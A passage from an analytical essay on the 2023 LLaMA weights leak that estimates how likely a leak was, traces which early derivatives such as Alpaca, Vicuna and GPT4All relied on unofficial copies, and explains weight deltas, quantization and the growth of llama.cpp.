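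Narayanan was writing after the leak, when it was easy to say it had been likely. The table gives some reason for caution, because if only one researcher in 10,000 would leak a model, even 4,000 recipients would probably have kept it private.

Being unsure about *q* also lowers the estimated chance of a leak. Suppose *q*, each recipient's chance of leaking, is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 19 in 10,000. With 2,000 recipients, the chance of a leak is 18% in the first case and 98% in the second, so the overall chance is 58%. Using the average of the two rates, 1 in 1,000, would give 86%. Anyone confident that thousands of recipients make a leak inevitable is therefore assuming a lot about how those recipients behave.

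However, LLaMA's recipients may not have been especially unlikely to share it. One reason is that Meta's safeguards were weak. In *llama-dl*, Presser, writing as shawwn, was shocked that the download link left in the torrent still worked. Meta had evidently not limited each link to one download or one computer, so an approved researcher could give a friend access by forwarding an email. Meta probably had not hidden a different mark in each copy of the weights to identify leakers either, since Di Ferrante found that the leaked weights matched another official copy. A more careful leaker could have removed the link and run little risk of being caught.

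Meta also gave mixed signals about how private the weights were. Guillaume Lample, a researcher who helped build LLaMA, announced on Twitter that the weights for all the models were "open and available", in a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New Facebook/Meta LLMs* (2023). The same day, a GitHub user pointed out that Meta had promised the models under the GPL, a licence that lets anyone copy and redistribute, in one statement but described a non-commercial licence in the model card. Some recipients may have thought there was little harm in passing on weights that Meta itself called open.

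Meta could have avoided most of the risk by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting researchers use the model there, an option the senators raised in their letter. But as Narayanan noted in the same answers, some research requires the weights themselves, including work on whether language models build an internal picture of the world.

### Why OPT-175B had not leaked

In the online discussion where the applicant described writing "None", another participant argued that the way Meta distributed LLaMA made a leak unavoidable. Someone replied that OPT-175B was also available only on request and still had not leaked. Meta had first offered OPT-175B ten months earlier.

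This is a good objection to the claim that any model sent to hundreds of researchers must leak. If each of the 668 approved entities had had a one in 100 chance of leaking, OPT-175B would almost certainly have got out. With a one in 1,000 chance, though, it would have stayed private about half the time. The absence of a leak is therefore evidence against very leaky recipients, and says little about whether LLaMA was likely to leak with several times as many. (The evidence is somewhat stronger if each entity gave several people access, or if Meta approved many more after July.)

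The number of recipients could by itself explain the different outcomes. If each recipient had a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking the model, going from 668 recipients to 4,000 would raise the chance of a leak from 49% to 98%. The number explains the speed of the leak less well, because the LLaMA torrent appeared within about a day of what looks like the first large batch of approvals, when Meta may have approved far fewer than 4,000 people. Something probably made LLaMA's recipients more willing to share it, or made other people more eager to get it from them.

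Stricter vetting may have played a part. For OPT-175B, Meta gave high priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, had an email address from a university or industry laboratory, and described their research plans in detail. Staff also screened each request by hand before sending a link. Meta has not described LLaMA's vetting in comparable detail, but an applicant with no publications would not have received high priority under the OPT-175B process.

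The larger difference between OPT-175B and LLaMA is probably in what an outsider could do with a leaked copy. Almost no hobbyists could have run OPT-175B, which is the same size as GPT-3 and too big for any single graphics processor of the time. The smallest LLaMA takes up about 13 gigabytes before quantization and fits on a high-end gaming card. In the announcement that Marginal Revolution reproduced, Lample also reported that the 13B LLaMA model beat OPT-175B on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters.

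Hobbyists also had less need of a leaked OPT, because Meta had made the smaller versions, up to 66 billion parameters, openly available for research and required an application only for the largest. With LLaMA, it required an application for all four sizes, including the ones that people could run at home. On the day of the announcement, a GitHub user asked Meta to follow its approach with OPT and release at least the LLaMA models that were no better than the 66-billion-parameter OPT. If Meta had agreed, a leak of the 65B model would have mattered to far fewer people.

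Meta received 4,500 requests for OPT-175B in under three months, and more than 100,000 for LLaMA in under five. ChatGPT came out between the two releases and interest in language models grew enormously, so not all of the extra demand was due to LLaMA's merits.

Two cases are too few to separate these explanations. Most likely, LLaMA was small enough and good enough that many people wanted it, and Meta had sent it to enough people that one of them leaked it. If so, OPT-175B is a poor guide to how long LLaMA would have stayed private.

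### What a likely leak implies

The more likely a later leak was, the less difference the March leak made. In the invented example used earlier, it added 40 projects compared with a restriction that was certain to hold, but only about 23 if there was an 86% chance of a later leak.

Even if a later leak was certain, the March leak would still have added 20 projects, because people got the weights sooner.

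A leak could have been likely and still have taken months to happen. Suppose each of 2,000 recipients had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking LLaMA over a year, spread evenly across it. The chance of at least one leak that year would be about 86%, but it would take just over four months to reach 50%. Counting from 3 March, that is early July, shortly before Meta released Llama 2. A person could therefore correctly call a leak likely in advance and still think that this one gave outsiders most of four extra months with the model.

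The speed of the actual leak suggests a shorter wait. On the same assumptions, the chance of a leak in the first week is only about 4%, yet the weights were out within a day or so of the first large batch of approvals. Either this was an unlikely event or recipients were more likely to leak than the assumed one in 1,000 a year. The second seems more plausible given the demand, and it suggests a wait of weeks rather than months. But this inference rests on a single leak. If the leaker was unusually determined and almost nobody else with access would have done the same, the weights could have stayed private for much longer.

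## Which early derivatives depended on leaked weights

Most of the best-known early derivatives of LLaMA (models made by modifying its weights) came from teams that could have got the weights from Meta. Only a few are recorded as having started from an unofficial copy. But the university teams usually published their models in a form that worked only alongside the original LLaMA, so the leak helped users of these models much more than it helped their developers.

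### Alpaca

On 6 March, in the interview he posted as shawwn, Presser guessed that a clever research group would need about a year to give LLaMA the kind of training that had turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT. A week later, five doctoral students and three faculty members at Stanford announced Alpaca, a version of the 7B LLaMA that followed instructions. Their method was simpler than OpenAI's and cost less than $600.

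Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, in *Alpaca*, explain that an academic team needed a strong base model, which LLaMA now provided, and a good set of instructions with answers. To build that set, they began with 175 examples that people had written for an earlier project, self-instruct. They showed some of these to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family, and had it write more of the same kind. According to the project's instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, they cut the cost by asking for 20 new instructions at a time. They ended up with 52,000 different instructions and answers for under $500.

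Fine-tuning the 7B LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight A100 chips, or 24 chip-hours, and cost under $100. The original training of the same model took about 82,000 chip-hours, a figure quoted in LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the announcement of a later chatbot.

The five students compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. This was surprisingly good for such a small model, but it doesn't show that the two were equally capable. With only 179 comparisons, chance could easily move the split by seven percentage points either way. The test instructions were also fairly easy, such as writing emails and social media posts. LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, later argued that the best chatbots answered these instructions so well that people struggled to tell the chatbots apart.

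On harder tests, Alpaca scored well below OpenAI's text-davinci-003. *GPT4All* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023) reports average scores on seven reasoning tests of 62.5 for Alpaca, 61.0 for the unmodified 7B LLaMA and 75.7 for text-davinci-003. Fine-tuning had taught LLaMA to answer in the style of OpenAI's model without making it much better at reasoning. In The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the faculty members, attributed much of Alpaca's performance to LLaMA and called the base model "still a key bottleneck". If he was right, Stanford's recipe was much less useful to someone who didn't have LLaMA.

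Stanford immediately published the 52,000 examples, the code for generating them and the training code. It held back the weights, and Taori and colleagues wrote that they had asked Meta for guidance on releasing them. Anyone could try Alpaca through an online demo, which filtered content and put a hidden statistical mark in the model's output. The team closed the demo on 21 March, eight days after the announcement, citing hosting costs and an inadequate content filter. It later published a weight delta, a file containing only the differences between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's.

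The announcement does not mention how Stanford got LLaMA. Only VentureBeat directly stated that the team had the weights from Meta. This is plausible, since Stanford was plainly eligible and a team working from a pirated copy would have taken a risk by asking Meta's permission to publish. The team also had enough time. If Meta sent out its first large batch of links on 1 March, the team had 12 days, while the training run took only three hours and the examples could be generated without LLaMA.

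Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford who had worked at Facebook, told the newspaper that "the race was on" as soon as LLaMA came out, and that somebody was bound to be first to fine-tune it in this way. Thousands of researchers had approved access, so something like Alpaca would almost certainly have appeared within weeks even if the weights had never leaked.

### Where the other projects got their weights

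The clearest use of an unofficial copy came on the same day. On the evening of 13 March, Eric J. Wang, a Stanford graduate outside the Alpaca team, was already publishing code to reproduce Alpaca with LoRA, the fine-tuning method described earlier. In his first instructions, *Alpaca (Low-Rank Edition)* (2023), the program downloaded LLaMA from decapoda-research/llama-7b-hf, a Hugging Face page that was not Meta's and was online a week after Meta had asked Hugging Face to take down earlier copies. Wang also used this copy to train *alpaca-lora-7b*, which he published under the name tloen with a training command that includes the copy's name.

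Even this case doesn't prove that Wang needed the leak. The decapoda-research copy might have come from the torrent or from someone Meta had approved. Wang could also have had Meta's approval and still used this copy. It was more convenient than Meta's own files because the uploader had already converted it to the format Hugging Face's software used. The notice on another unofficial copy, Hugging Face's *llama 7b*, limited it to people who had Meta's approval but had lost their files or had trouble converting them.

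The leak's effect on users of Wang's project is easier to establish. The project, whose later instructions appear in Ecosyste.ms' *Instruct-tune LLaMA on consumer hardware*, included a script that downloaded the base model automatically, so users did not have to fill in Meta's form, although some may have done. Training took a few hours on one RTX 4090, a gaming card. By mid-April users had contributed dozens of their own fine-tunings, covering all four sizes of LLaMA.

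Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the 13B LLaMA into a chatbot on the messaging service Discord. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, he said he had downloaded his copy legitimately, so being a hobbyist, or even a 4chan user, did not necessarily mean having a leaked copy.

The software company Nomic AI released GPT4All in late March. The company collected about a million answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo between 20 and 26 March, cut them to 437,605, and used them to fine-tune the 7B LLaMA with LoRA. (The Google engineer's memo dates the release to 25 March, before Nomic finished collecting the data.) Anand and colleagues, who include Nomic's founders, describe GPT4All as one of several grassroots efforts that followed the leak, but do not say which copy of LLaMA they used. A contributor to Nomic AI's *gpt4all-lora*, under the username zpn, posted the full LLaMA weights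 on Hugging Face in *llama-7b*. That page does not list a source for the files, and Nomic may have trained on a different copy.

Students and professors at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, UC San Diego and a university in Abu Dhabi made Vicuna by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Koala was a similar chatbot from Berkeley. Both teams clearly qualified for access under Meta's terms, and it would be surprising if nobody in either group had it, but their eligibility doesn't show whether they used weights from Meta or leaked copies.

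| Project | Date in 2023 | Makers | Source of the LLaMA weights | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13 March | Stanford | Meta, according to VentureBeat | Data and code; later a weight delta |
| Alpaca-LoRA | 13 March | Eric J. Wang | Unofficial Hugging Face copy | Code and a LoRA update, with a script that fetched LLaMA |
| GPT4All | Late March | Nomic AI | Unknown | Data, code, a LoRA update and a complete quantized model |
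| Vicuna | 30 March | LMSYS, a group from five universities | Unknown | Weight deltas; complete models from 22 June |
| Koala | 3 April | Berkeley | Unknown | Weight delta |
| Complete Koala 13B | 7 April | TheBloke, a hobbyist | Unknown | Complete model |
| Complete Koala 7B | Unknown | A hobbyist | Unofficial Hugging Face copy | Complete model |
| MiniGPT-4 | By 17 April | King Abdullah University of Science and Technology | Unknown | An add-on for Vicuna |

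The source of the weights used for Vicuna and Koala is unknown, so it would be wrong to count the two models as products of the leak, as some accounts do, or to state as fact that Meta supplied the weights. In judging how much difference the leak made, though, where a team got its weights matters less than whether it could have got them another way. A Berkeley researcher who used the torrent because it was quicker would probably have made the same chatbot with Meta's copy, perhaps a few days later.

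The university teams could have depended on the leak indirectly, if they had built on work by people who had only a leaked copy. Most of the borrowing on record was among the universities. LMSYS adapted Stanford's training code for Vicuna and thanked members of the Alpaca and Koala teams for advice. The code for converting Meta's files to Hugging Face's format is a possible exception. Wang used a version by the developer zphang, and Stanford's instructions refer to a pull request that was probably the same work. Anyone with the weights could have written and tested it, whether or not Meta had approved them. Nomic borrowed more directly from hobbyists, since its chat program was a modified copy of alpaca.cpp, a tool for running Alpaca on an ordinary processor.

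### Making a derivative and using one

Only one team needs LLaMA's weights to make a derivative. If Meta approves that team, its members can train the model, study it and write a paper without the leak. But anyone who wants to run the derivative on their own computer also needs LLaMA's weights, because a fine-tuned model consists of those weights with mostly small changes. A public demo lets people use the model without having the weights, since it runs on the team's machines, but they can't alter it and they lose access when the team switches it off, as Alpaca's users did after eight days.

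The deltas were a way of publishing a derivative without publishing LLaMA. If *W* stands for LLaMA's weights and *V* for Vicuna's, LMSYS released only the difference:

*D* = *V* − *W*

A user who had LLaMA's weights could add the delta to them and recover the fine-tuned model's weights. For example, if fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.42 to 0.45, the delta contains 0.03, and the user needs the original 0.42 to recover the 0.45. LMSYS chose this format "to comply with the LLaMA model license", according to the instructions for FastChat, its software for training and running chatbots. Berkeley's team gave the same reason for Koala in documentation that a user reposted on Hugging Face as *Koala 7b*.

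A LoRA update has the same limitation, though it is far smaller. GPT4All's was 8.4 megabytes, about 1/1,600 the size of the 7B LLaMA.

A delta is useless without LLaMA's weights, which Meta had given to only a small share of the people who wanted them. The deltas were therefore useful to a wider public only because unofficial copies of the weights were circulating. Users could combine a delta with one of these copies themselves or download a version that someone else had already combined.

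LMSYS seems to have expected this wider public. Its *Vicuna Model Card* listed hobbyists among the primary intended users, though Meta's terms excluded most of them. The card also warned that nobody could use the delta directly. The MiniGPT-4 team, whose software let people chat with Vicuna about an image, was more open about it. Its *How to Prepare Vicuna Weight* told users to get the LLaMA weights by following Hugging Face's guide "or from the Internet". Willison (2023) noted in *MiniGPT-4* that the team's own file was only 45 megabytes, but users also needed the much larger LLaMA and Vicuna weights.

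Someone who kept to the official route could get stuck. In *Prepare Vicuna Weights*, a user called cleblainclb wanted to run InstructBLIP, another image model that depended on Vicuna, but had received no answer to a request for the LLaMA weights. The user asked whether there was a "really open" alternative.

Hobbyists soon made the extra step unnecessary by publishing complete models. Berkeley announced Koala on 3 April, and Featherless AI's *Koala-13B-HF* (2023) dates TheBloke's complete version to 7 April. For Hugging Face's *Koala*, a hobbyist combined Berkeley's 7B delta with nyanko7's upload of LLaMA, *LLaMA-7B*, and published the whole model. Another user, myaniu, did the same with a Vicuna delta and posted the result as *Vicuna-7B*, under a licence permitting commercial use that they had no right to grant.

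These complete versions were useful even to people who already had LLaMA, because combining the 13B Vicuna delta with the original weights by the standard method took about 60 gigabytes of memory, more than most home computers had. LMSYS also offered a slower method that needed less than 16 gigabytes.

Publishing complete models also undid the protection that the deltas gave Meta. Anyone with both the complete model *V* and the delta *D* can recover LLaMA's weights *W* by subtraction (*V* − *D* = *W*), apart from small rounding errors. If the restriction had otherwise held, the first person to publish a complete Vicuna would in effect have leaked LLaMA. After the leak on 3 March, doing so revealed little that was still private, which probably made people more willing to do it.

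Nomic AI published a complete model from the start. It wrote in the instructions for *GPT4All* that it was "not distributing a LLaMa 7B checkpoint", but it also offered a quantized model that ran without any other weights. That file must have contained LLaMA's weights in compressed form, with Nomic's changes. In *gpt4all*, on 29 March, Willison (2023) called it the easiest way to get a LLaMA-based chatbot running on one's own computer. It was a 3.9-gigabyte download, with ready-made programs for Mac, Windows and Linux.

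The response to GPT4All gives some idea of how many people Meta's official channel would have missed. Its GitHub page collected more than 20,000 stars, which work like bookmarks, in its first week, and Nomic's Discord server grew to over 10,000 people. Neither number is a count of users. Some of these people may have had Meta's permission, but Meta had reportedly sent LLaMA to only about 4,000 outside researchers, so most of GPT4All's followers can't have been among them.

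LMSYS switched from publishing deltas to publishing complete Vicuna models on 22 June, 12 weeks after the first release and nearly a month before Llama 2. FastChat's release notes record the change without a reason. By then, complete LLaMA derivatives had been on Hugging Face since early April, and the deltas were probably causing users more trouble than they saved Meta.

### Whether the published recipes would have been enough

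One could argue that the leak had little effect because the most valuable parts of these projects were the data and methods, which the teams would have published anyway. Stanford released both while withholding the weights out of deference to Meta, so there is little reason to think its decision depended on the leak. Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, was excited mainly by Alpaca's proof that 52,000 examples and $100 of computing were enough to make even the smallest LLaMA follow instructions. People could learn that from the announcement alone.

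Developers could also apply Stanford's recipe to other models. Stanford's instructions include a command for training the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT, Meta's earlier model, with the same script and data. Other developers cleaned up the 52,000 examples, translated them into Portuguese, Catalan and other languages, or had GPT-4 write new ones, and none of that required LLaMA.

GPT4All provides a rough test of how much the base model mattered, because Nomic built versions on both LLaMA and GPT-J, the older EleutherAI model. After the first release, Nomic found that many users wanted a model they could use commercially, which LLaMA's licence ruled out. It therefore repeated the training on GPT-J, whose licence allowed commercial use. The new version did not beat other leading open models, and Nomic went back to LLaMA for the next one, this time the 13B model, because it was better to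 start with. Anand and colleagues give these averages on the same seven reasoning tests:

| Base model | Score before fine-tuning | Score of the GPT4All version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 58.4 | 57.8 to 58.6 |
| LLaMA 7B | 61.0 | 60.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | 63.0 | 65.3 |

Nomic's 7B LLaMA model scored about two points higher than its GPT-J models on reasoning tests, and its 13B LLaMA model scored about seven points higher. Some of the larger gap comes from the training data, since Nomic used more examples for the 13B model and added a set from the software company Databricks. The tests don't measure conversation, so they may understate or overstate the difference a user would notice. But the models rank in the same order before and after fine-tuning, which supports Hashimoto's view that the base model was the bottleneck.

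The reply is therefore right about the recipes but only partly right about the results. If the restriction had held, hobbyists could still have followed Stanford's method in March and run a chatbot on their own computers, probably based on GPT-J or OPT. It would have been worse than the ones they got, and the difference mattered enough to Nomic that the company returned to a base model its users couldn't use commercially. Hobbyists would have had to make do with the weaker chatbot until a better open model arrived.

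## Running LLaMA on home computers

Most people who downloaded LLaMA in the first days after the leak had no good way to run it. Meta's code required Nvidia hardware, and even the smallest model was too big for most gaming cards. Analytics India Magazine reported that people who tried the model over the first weekend found its size to be one of the biggest problems. By the following weekend, hobbyists had largely solved the size problem. Most of their methods predated LLaMA, but the leak gave many more people the files they needed to test the new software and adapt it to their own machines.

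### How quantization shrinks a model

Meta's files stored each weight as a 16-bit number, or two bytes. The 7B model has 6.74 billion weights, so it needs about 13.5 gigabytes of memory. A computer uses nearly all of the weights to produce each token (a word or part of a word). If they don't fit in memory, it has to keep fetching them from disk, which is far slower. Many laptops in 2023 had only 8 or 16 gigabytes of memory, and other programs needed some of that.

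Quantization saves space by storing the weights less precisely. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, which is too few to cover all the weights in a model well. The software therefore divides the weights into small blocks, for instance of 32, and gives each block its own scale. A simple version works like this:

1. Find the largest weight in the block, ignoring minus signs. Suppose it is 0.14.
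2. Divide it by 7 to get the scale, here 0.02.
3. Divide every weight in the block by the scale and round to the nearest whole number. The results run from −7 to 7, so each fits in four bits. A weight of 0.053 becomes 2.65, which rounds to 3.
4. Store the 32 small numbers and the scale.
5. To run the model, multiply each small number by the scale. The 3 becomes 0.06, which is close to the original 0.053.

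The error in this block is at most half the scale, or 0.01. If the block also contained a weight of 0.7, the scale would rise to 0.1, and the 0.053 would round to 0.1, almost twice its true value. Small blocks help because an unusually large weight can reduce the accuracy of only the 31 other weights in its block.

The scales take up space too. A 32-bit scale for every 32 weights adds one bit per weight, which makes five bits in all. For the 7B model, that gives

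6.74 billion × 5 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 4.21 billion bytes

The earliest version of llama.cpp, Georgi Gerganov's program for running LLaMA on a MacBook, seems to have used this format. His original instructions, *llama.cpp* (2023), include a test log listing the 7B model's size as 4,017.27 megabytes. At 1,048,576 bytes per megabyte, that is also 4.21 billion bytes. With 16-bit scales, the model would have taken up only about 3.8 billion bytes.

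The same calculation works for the 65B model. Its 65.2 billion weights take up about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits, more than almost any home computer could hold, but about 41 gigabytes at five bits. Justine Tunney, a programmer who worked on llama.cpp, listed the quantized files in a post on her website (2023) at 3.9G for the 7B model and 38G for the 65B. These are binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger than ordinary ones, and they match the calculation. The figures in llama.cpp's own documentation, *quantize*, are within about 3% of it for all four sizes:

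| Model | At 16 bits (GB) | At 5 bits (GB) | At 5 bits (binary GB) | Size in the documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 13.5 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 13B | 26.0 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| 30B | 65.0 | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| 65B | 130.4 | 40.8 | 38.0 | 38.5 |

At first it was unclear how much the rounding harmed LLaMA's output, and Gerganov wrote in his instructions that he didn't know. Other hobbyists were more confident. According to one of their guides, which a GitHub user saved as a backup (cedrickchee, 2023, *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer*), four-bit weights lose effectively no quality if made with GPTQ, a method that adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error. This claim was probably too strong, and llama.cpp at first used simpler rounding. But most hobbyists could not run the full-precision model at all, so even a noticeable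 loss was worth accepting.

### How Gerganov came to write llama.cpp

Gerganov was a software developer in Bulgaria with a master's degree in medical physics. In the week after he released llama.cpp, he told The Changelog, a software podcast, that he had been a "non-believer" in AI until a few months earlier. In September 2022 he was writing ggml, a small library in the programming language C for the matrix arithmetic that neural networks use, mostly as a hobby. He tried it on GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model whose weights anyone could download, and posted the result online, but almost nobody was interested.

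A day or two later, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model, along with its weights. Gerganov looked at the code and realised he had already written about 90% of what he needed to run it. His version, whisper.cpp, became popular. One of the podcast's hosts said transcribing an episode on his Mac had taken about 20 hours with OpenAI's code and four or five minutes with Gerganov's. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because Gerganov's program used a quicker and less thorough search by default, and the host thought he might have set up OpenAI's version badly.

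When LLaMA came out, Gerganov also had code for GPT-J and had recently added four-bit quantization to ggml while experimenting with Whisper. He estimated that the 65B LLaMA would need about 40 gigabytes of memory at four bits, so it could run on a MacBook. LLaMA's design was close to GPT-J's, so he only had to modify that code, which he did after work on Friday 10 March. The first files in his repository, *llama.cpp* (2023), date from 20:56 that evening, and before midnight he had fixed a bug that made the program produce garbage.

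He warned users that he had "hacked" the program in an evening and had no idea whether it worked correctly. He had tested only the 7B model, whose text usually got much worse after 30 or 40 tokens. Still, the model produced about 18 tokens a second on his MacBook, which is faster than most people read.

Gerganov's preparation therefore had almost nothing to do with the leak. He developed the library, the quantization and the earlier ports using models that anyone could download. LLaMA added a model that many people wanted to run. The GPT-2 version had attracted no attention, while llama.cpp, according to Tunney, had 19,000 stars on GitHub by 5 April, less than four weeks after its release. Some of the difference must be due to ChatGPT, which came out between the two. When the podcast's hosts asked why people were so excited, Gerganov guessed that it was the ChatGPT hype and the appeal of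 having a chat assistant on one's own device.

### The first demonstrations

Willison had the program running on his laptop less than ten hours after the first files appeared. That evening he started a set of notes, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro* (2023). When he asked the 7B model to continue a sentence about the first man on the moon, it correctly gave Neil Armstrong's age, middle initial and landing date. It did much worse when he asked for punning names for a coffee shop run by otters, offering "The Sheep and Shovel". The next day he tried the 13B model with beavers instead, and it ended up repeating the word "beaver".

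By 12 March, Rickard had also run the 13B model on a laptop (*Local LLaMA on a Mac M1*, 2023). Like Willison's, his machine had 64 gigabytes of memory, far more than most people's. In updates to his essay comparing LLaMA with Stable Diffusion, Willison recorded others running LLaMA on much weaker hardware. Artem Andreenko ran the 7B model on a Raspberry Pi with 4 gigabytes of memory on 12 March, at about ten seconds per token, and Anish Thite got LLaMA working on a Pixel 6 phone on 13 March, at 26 seconds per token.

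These speeds were too slow for practical use. A 100-token reply (about 75 words) would have taken 17 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and 43 minutes on the phone, compared with under six seconds on Gerganov's MacBook. The quantized model would have filled nearly all of the Raspberry Pi's memory, leaving too little for the operating system and the program's working data, so the machine probably had to keep rereading the weights from storage. Still, the demonstrations showed that the remaining problem was mainly speed, which programmers could work on.

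### Where Gerganov and the users got the weights

Llama.cpp did not include the weights, so users had to find their own. The podcast's hosts asked Gerganov whether he had agreed to Meta's strict terms to get access. He answered, "I submitted a form, but…", and the hosts laughed. He added that he had read the terms and that he thought he was in the clear because he wasn't distributing the model. He seemed to be hinting that he had used a leaked copy, perhaps while waiting for Meta to reply, but he never said so, and Meta may have approved him.

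In his notes, Willison told readers they could fill in Meta's form or use the torrent, which he reached through the "cheeky pull request" on Meta's GitHub page.

The project's official advice soon became stricter. On 24 March, Mulder (2023), in *Update README.md*, added a bold warning against posting links to model downloads anywhere in the repository, and told people to request access from Facebook. However, his link led to pull request 73 on Meta's LLaMA page, not to the application form. This was apparently the same proposal that had put the torrent's address beside the form. The previous instructions had used the same link, so he may not have noticed. In April, Tunney also told new users to request access from Meta, and referred them to Willison's blog for help getting started. Anyone who followed either piece of advice was a click or two from the torrent, so the advice is poor evidence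 of where users got their copies.

GNU Guix, a project that packages free software for easy installation, provides clearer evidence. On 25 March, Graves (2023), in *LLaMA.cpp*, proposed adding llama.cpp to the collection because the weights were "available as torrent download", so people could use the whole model on their own computers. A Guix developer accepted the proposal two weeks later. Graves might have packaged the program without the leak, but he evidently assumed that its users would rely on it.

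### Who improved the program

In an early version of the project's instructions, *Inference of Facebook's LLaMA model in pure C/C++*, Gerganov predicted that the community would add most new features. By then, the program ran on Linux and Windows as well as Macs, and the instructions included a demonstration on a Pixel 5 phone.

Tunney gives the best account of how this worked, describing a change to the way llama.cpp loaded the weights. The original program read the weights from disk and copied them into its own memory. Operating systems also keep recently read files in memory, so the same weights could take up space twice. The change used memory mapping, which lets a program use the operating system's copy directly. Tunney reported that it made loading 100 times faster and halved the memory needed, so that a PC with 32 gigabytes could comfortably run the 30B model. One user reported running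 the 13B model on an old Android phone.

A user called apaz-cli started the work on faster loading with a version that loaded the model 18% faster. Tunney then wrote a quick, untidy experiment to show that loading could be almost instant. About a week later another user, Slaren, noticed that the 7B weights were already in the right order in the file, and wrote the first version that went into the main program. Another user, oKatanaaa, did most of the work to support Windows. The larger models were harder because the program had to combine weights from several files, so Tunney designed a new file format for them.

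According to Tunney, Slaren was an anonymous person from 4chan who became a key collaborator on an important piece of software, something the technology industry wasn't used to. Slaren was quite likely using a leaked copy, since the torrent had been posted on 4chan, but this is unproven. Someone can be anonymous on GitHub and still apply to Meta under their own name, and Ortega, the 4chan user who built a Discord chatbot, said his own copy was legitimate.

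Tunney had to write a separate tool to convert old files to the new format, because many people had deleted Meta's original files to save disk space. So by the end of March, a sizeable group of people were keeping quantized copies of LLaMA on their own computers and using them often enough to care how long they took to load.

### Other tools and forums

Others got LLaMA running on modest hardware before Gerganov did. On 7 March, Vice reported that 4chan members were claiming to run it on their own machines. Two days later, the guide that cedrickchee copied was updated with instructions for running the four-bit 7B model on graphics cards with only 6 gigabytes of memory. A person with an ordinary gaming computer could use LLaMA the day before llama.cpp came out, although the setup was much more complicated than llama.cpp's.

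The guide covered three programs: text-generation-webui, which lets people use a model through a web browser, and KoboldAI and TavernAI, which are popular for interactive stories and role-play. These hobbyists relied openly on the leak. The guide told readers to download the weights by torrent and linked to versions that other people had already converted or quantized, so readers didn't have to do this themselves.

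But these hobbyists did not all get the weights from the same source. In a comment under the guide, cedrickchee said that their weights came from Meta's servers and asked people not to post questions about torrents there. This does not establish that Meta had approved cedrickchee's access, because the download link that Presser found in the torrent also led to Meta's servers until Meta shut it off.

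At least one program, KoboldAI, already worked with other language models, and users had to patch it to run LLaMA. So the leak gave existing hobbyists a much better model. Without the leak, they would have kept using older models, and probably fewer people would have joined them.

### Whether the software needed the leak

Writing llama.cpp took only one person with the weights. Meta had published its code for running LLaMA, so anyone could study the model's design, and Gerganov needed the weights mainly to convert them and check the output. Any of the roughly 4,000 researchers who reportedly had access could have published a similar program without sharing Meta's files. Some of them were already trying to run LLaMA on gaming cards on 2 March, before the leak. The techniques were not secret either, and Rickard believed that Fabrice Bellard, whose library had inspired ggml, was using similar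 ones in his TextSynth service. If Gerganov had never had the weights, somebody else would probably have written a similar program.

The leak is harder to discount when considering the program's users. Everyone who reported that the program worked on a new device, or reported a bug in LLaMA's output, had their own copy of the weights. Approved researchers could have done some of this testing, and a few hundred active users are enough to sustain a software project. But many of those researchers had access to data-centre chips, so they had less reason to get a model running on an old phone. They also would have been barred from sharing the quantized files, which would have made it harder for other people to join in.

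Contributors could have done some of the work without LLaMA. Memory mapping, for example, works for any large model, and they could have tested it on GPT-J. By 31 March Gerganov had made ggml work with Cerebras-GPT, a set of openly licensed models released three days earlier, as Willison noted in *9 posts tagged “georgi-gerganov”*. However, volunteers tend to work on software that they and others use. Gerganov told The Changelog that his earlier projects had drawn few contributions and that this changed with Whisper and LLaMA.

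OpenAI had released Whisper's weights openly, and a good model that people could legally download was enough to attract both users and skilled contributors to whisper.cpp. The same would probably have happened with a language model as good as LLaMA, but in March 2023 nobody had openly released one that was also small enough for a home computer. Without the leak, llama.cpp would probably still have existed in some form, but with far fewer users that spring and fewer contributors.

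### What became of llama.cpp

Llama.cpp soon stopped depending on leaked weights. On 20 July 2023, two days after Meta released Llama 2, Wu's *Running Llama2 Locally on a M1 Mac* (2023) described running the 13B chat version with llama.cpp and called the setup trivial. Wu was amazed that people now adapted and quantized new models within a day or two of release. Four months of work on the first LLaMA had clearly helped, since the software and its community were ready when Meta's open model arrived.

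By May 2026, llama.cpp had more than 109,000 stars on GitHub. Gerganov's team, ggml.ai, had joined Hugging Face on 20 February. Willison wrote that day that it was hard to overstate Gerganov's impact, and credited llama.cpp with starting the movement to run language models locally. In June 2026, Gerganov wrote that he had been using Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, locally for small coding tasks almost every day for a month and a half. Willison ran a quantized version of the same model that took up 16.8 gigabytes instead of 55.6. It used just under five bits per weight, about the same as Gerganov's first release.

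Almost none of this depends directly on the leak any more, because the makers of today's popular local models publish the weights themselves. Any lasting effect more likely came through the people who joined early. A later contributor recalled in *GGML and llama.cpp join Hugging Face* (2026) that he or she discovered the project in early 2023 as a final-year student in France. Slaren was still involved in August 2024, when he helped Gerganov write an introduction to ggml. If the weights had not leaked, some of these people might have joined later or worked on something else, and a different program might have become the standard. But from July 2023, Llama 2 and the open models that followed would have given programmers plenty of reason to write such a program.

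## How long the delay would have been without the leak

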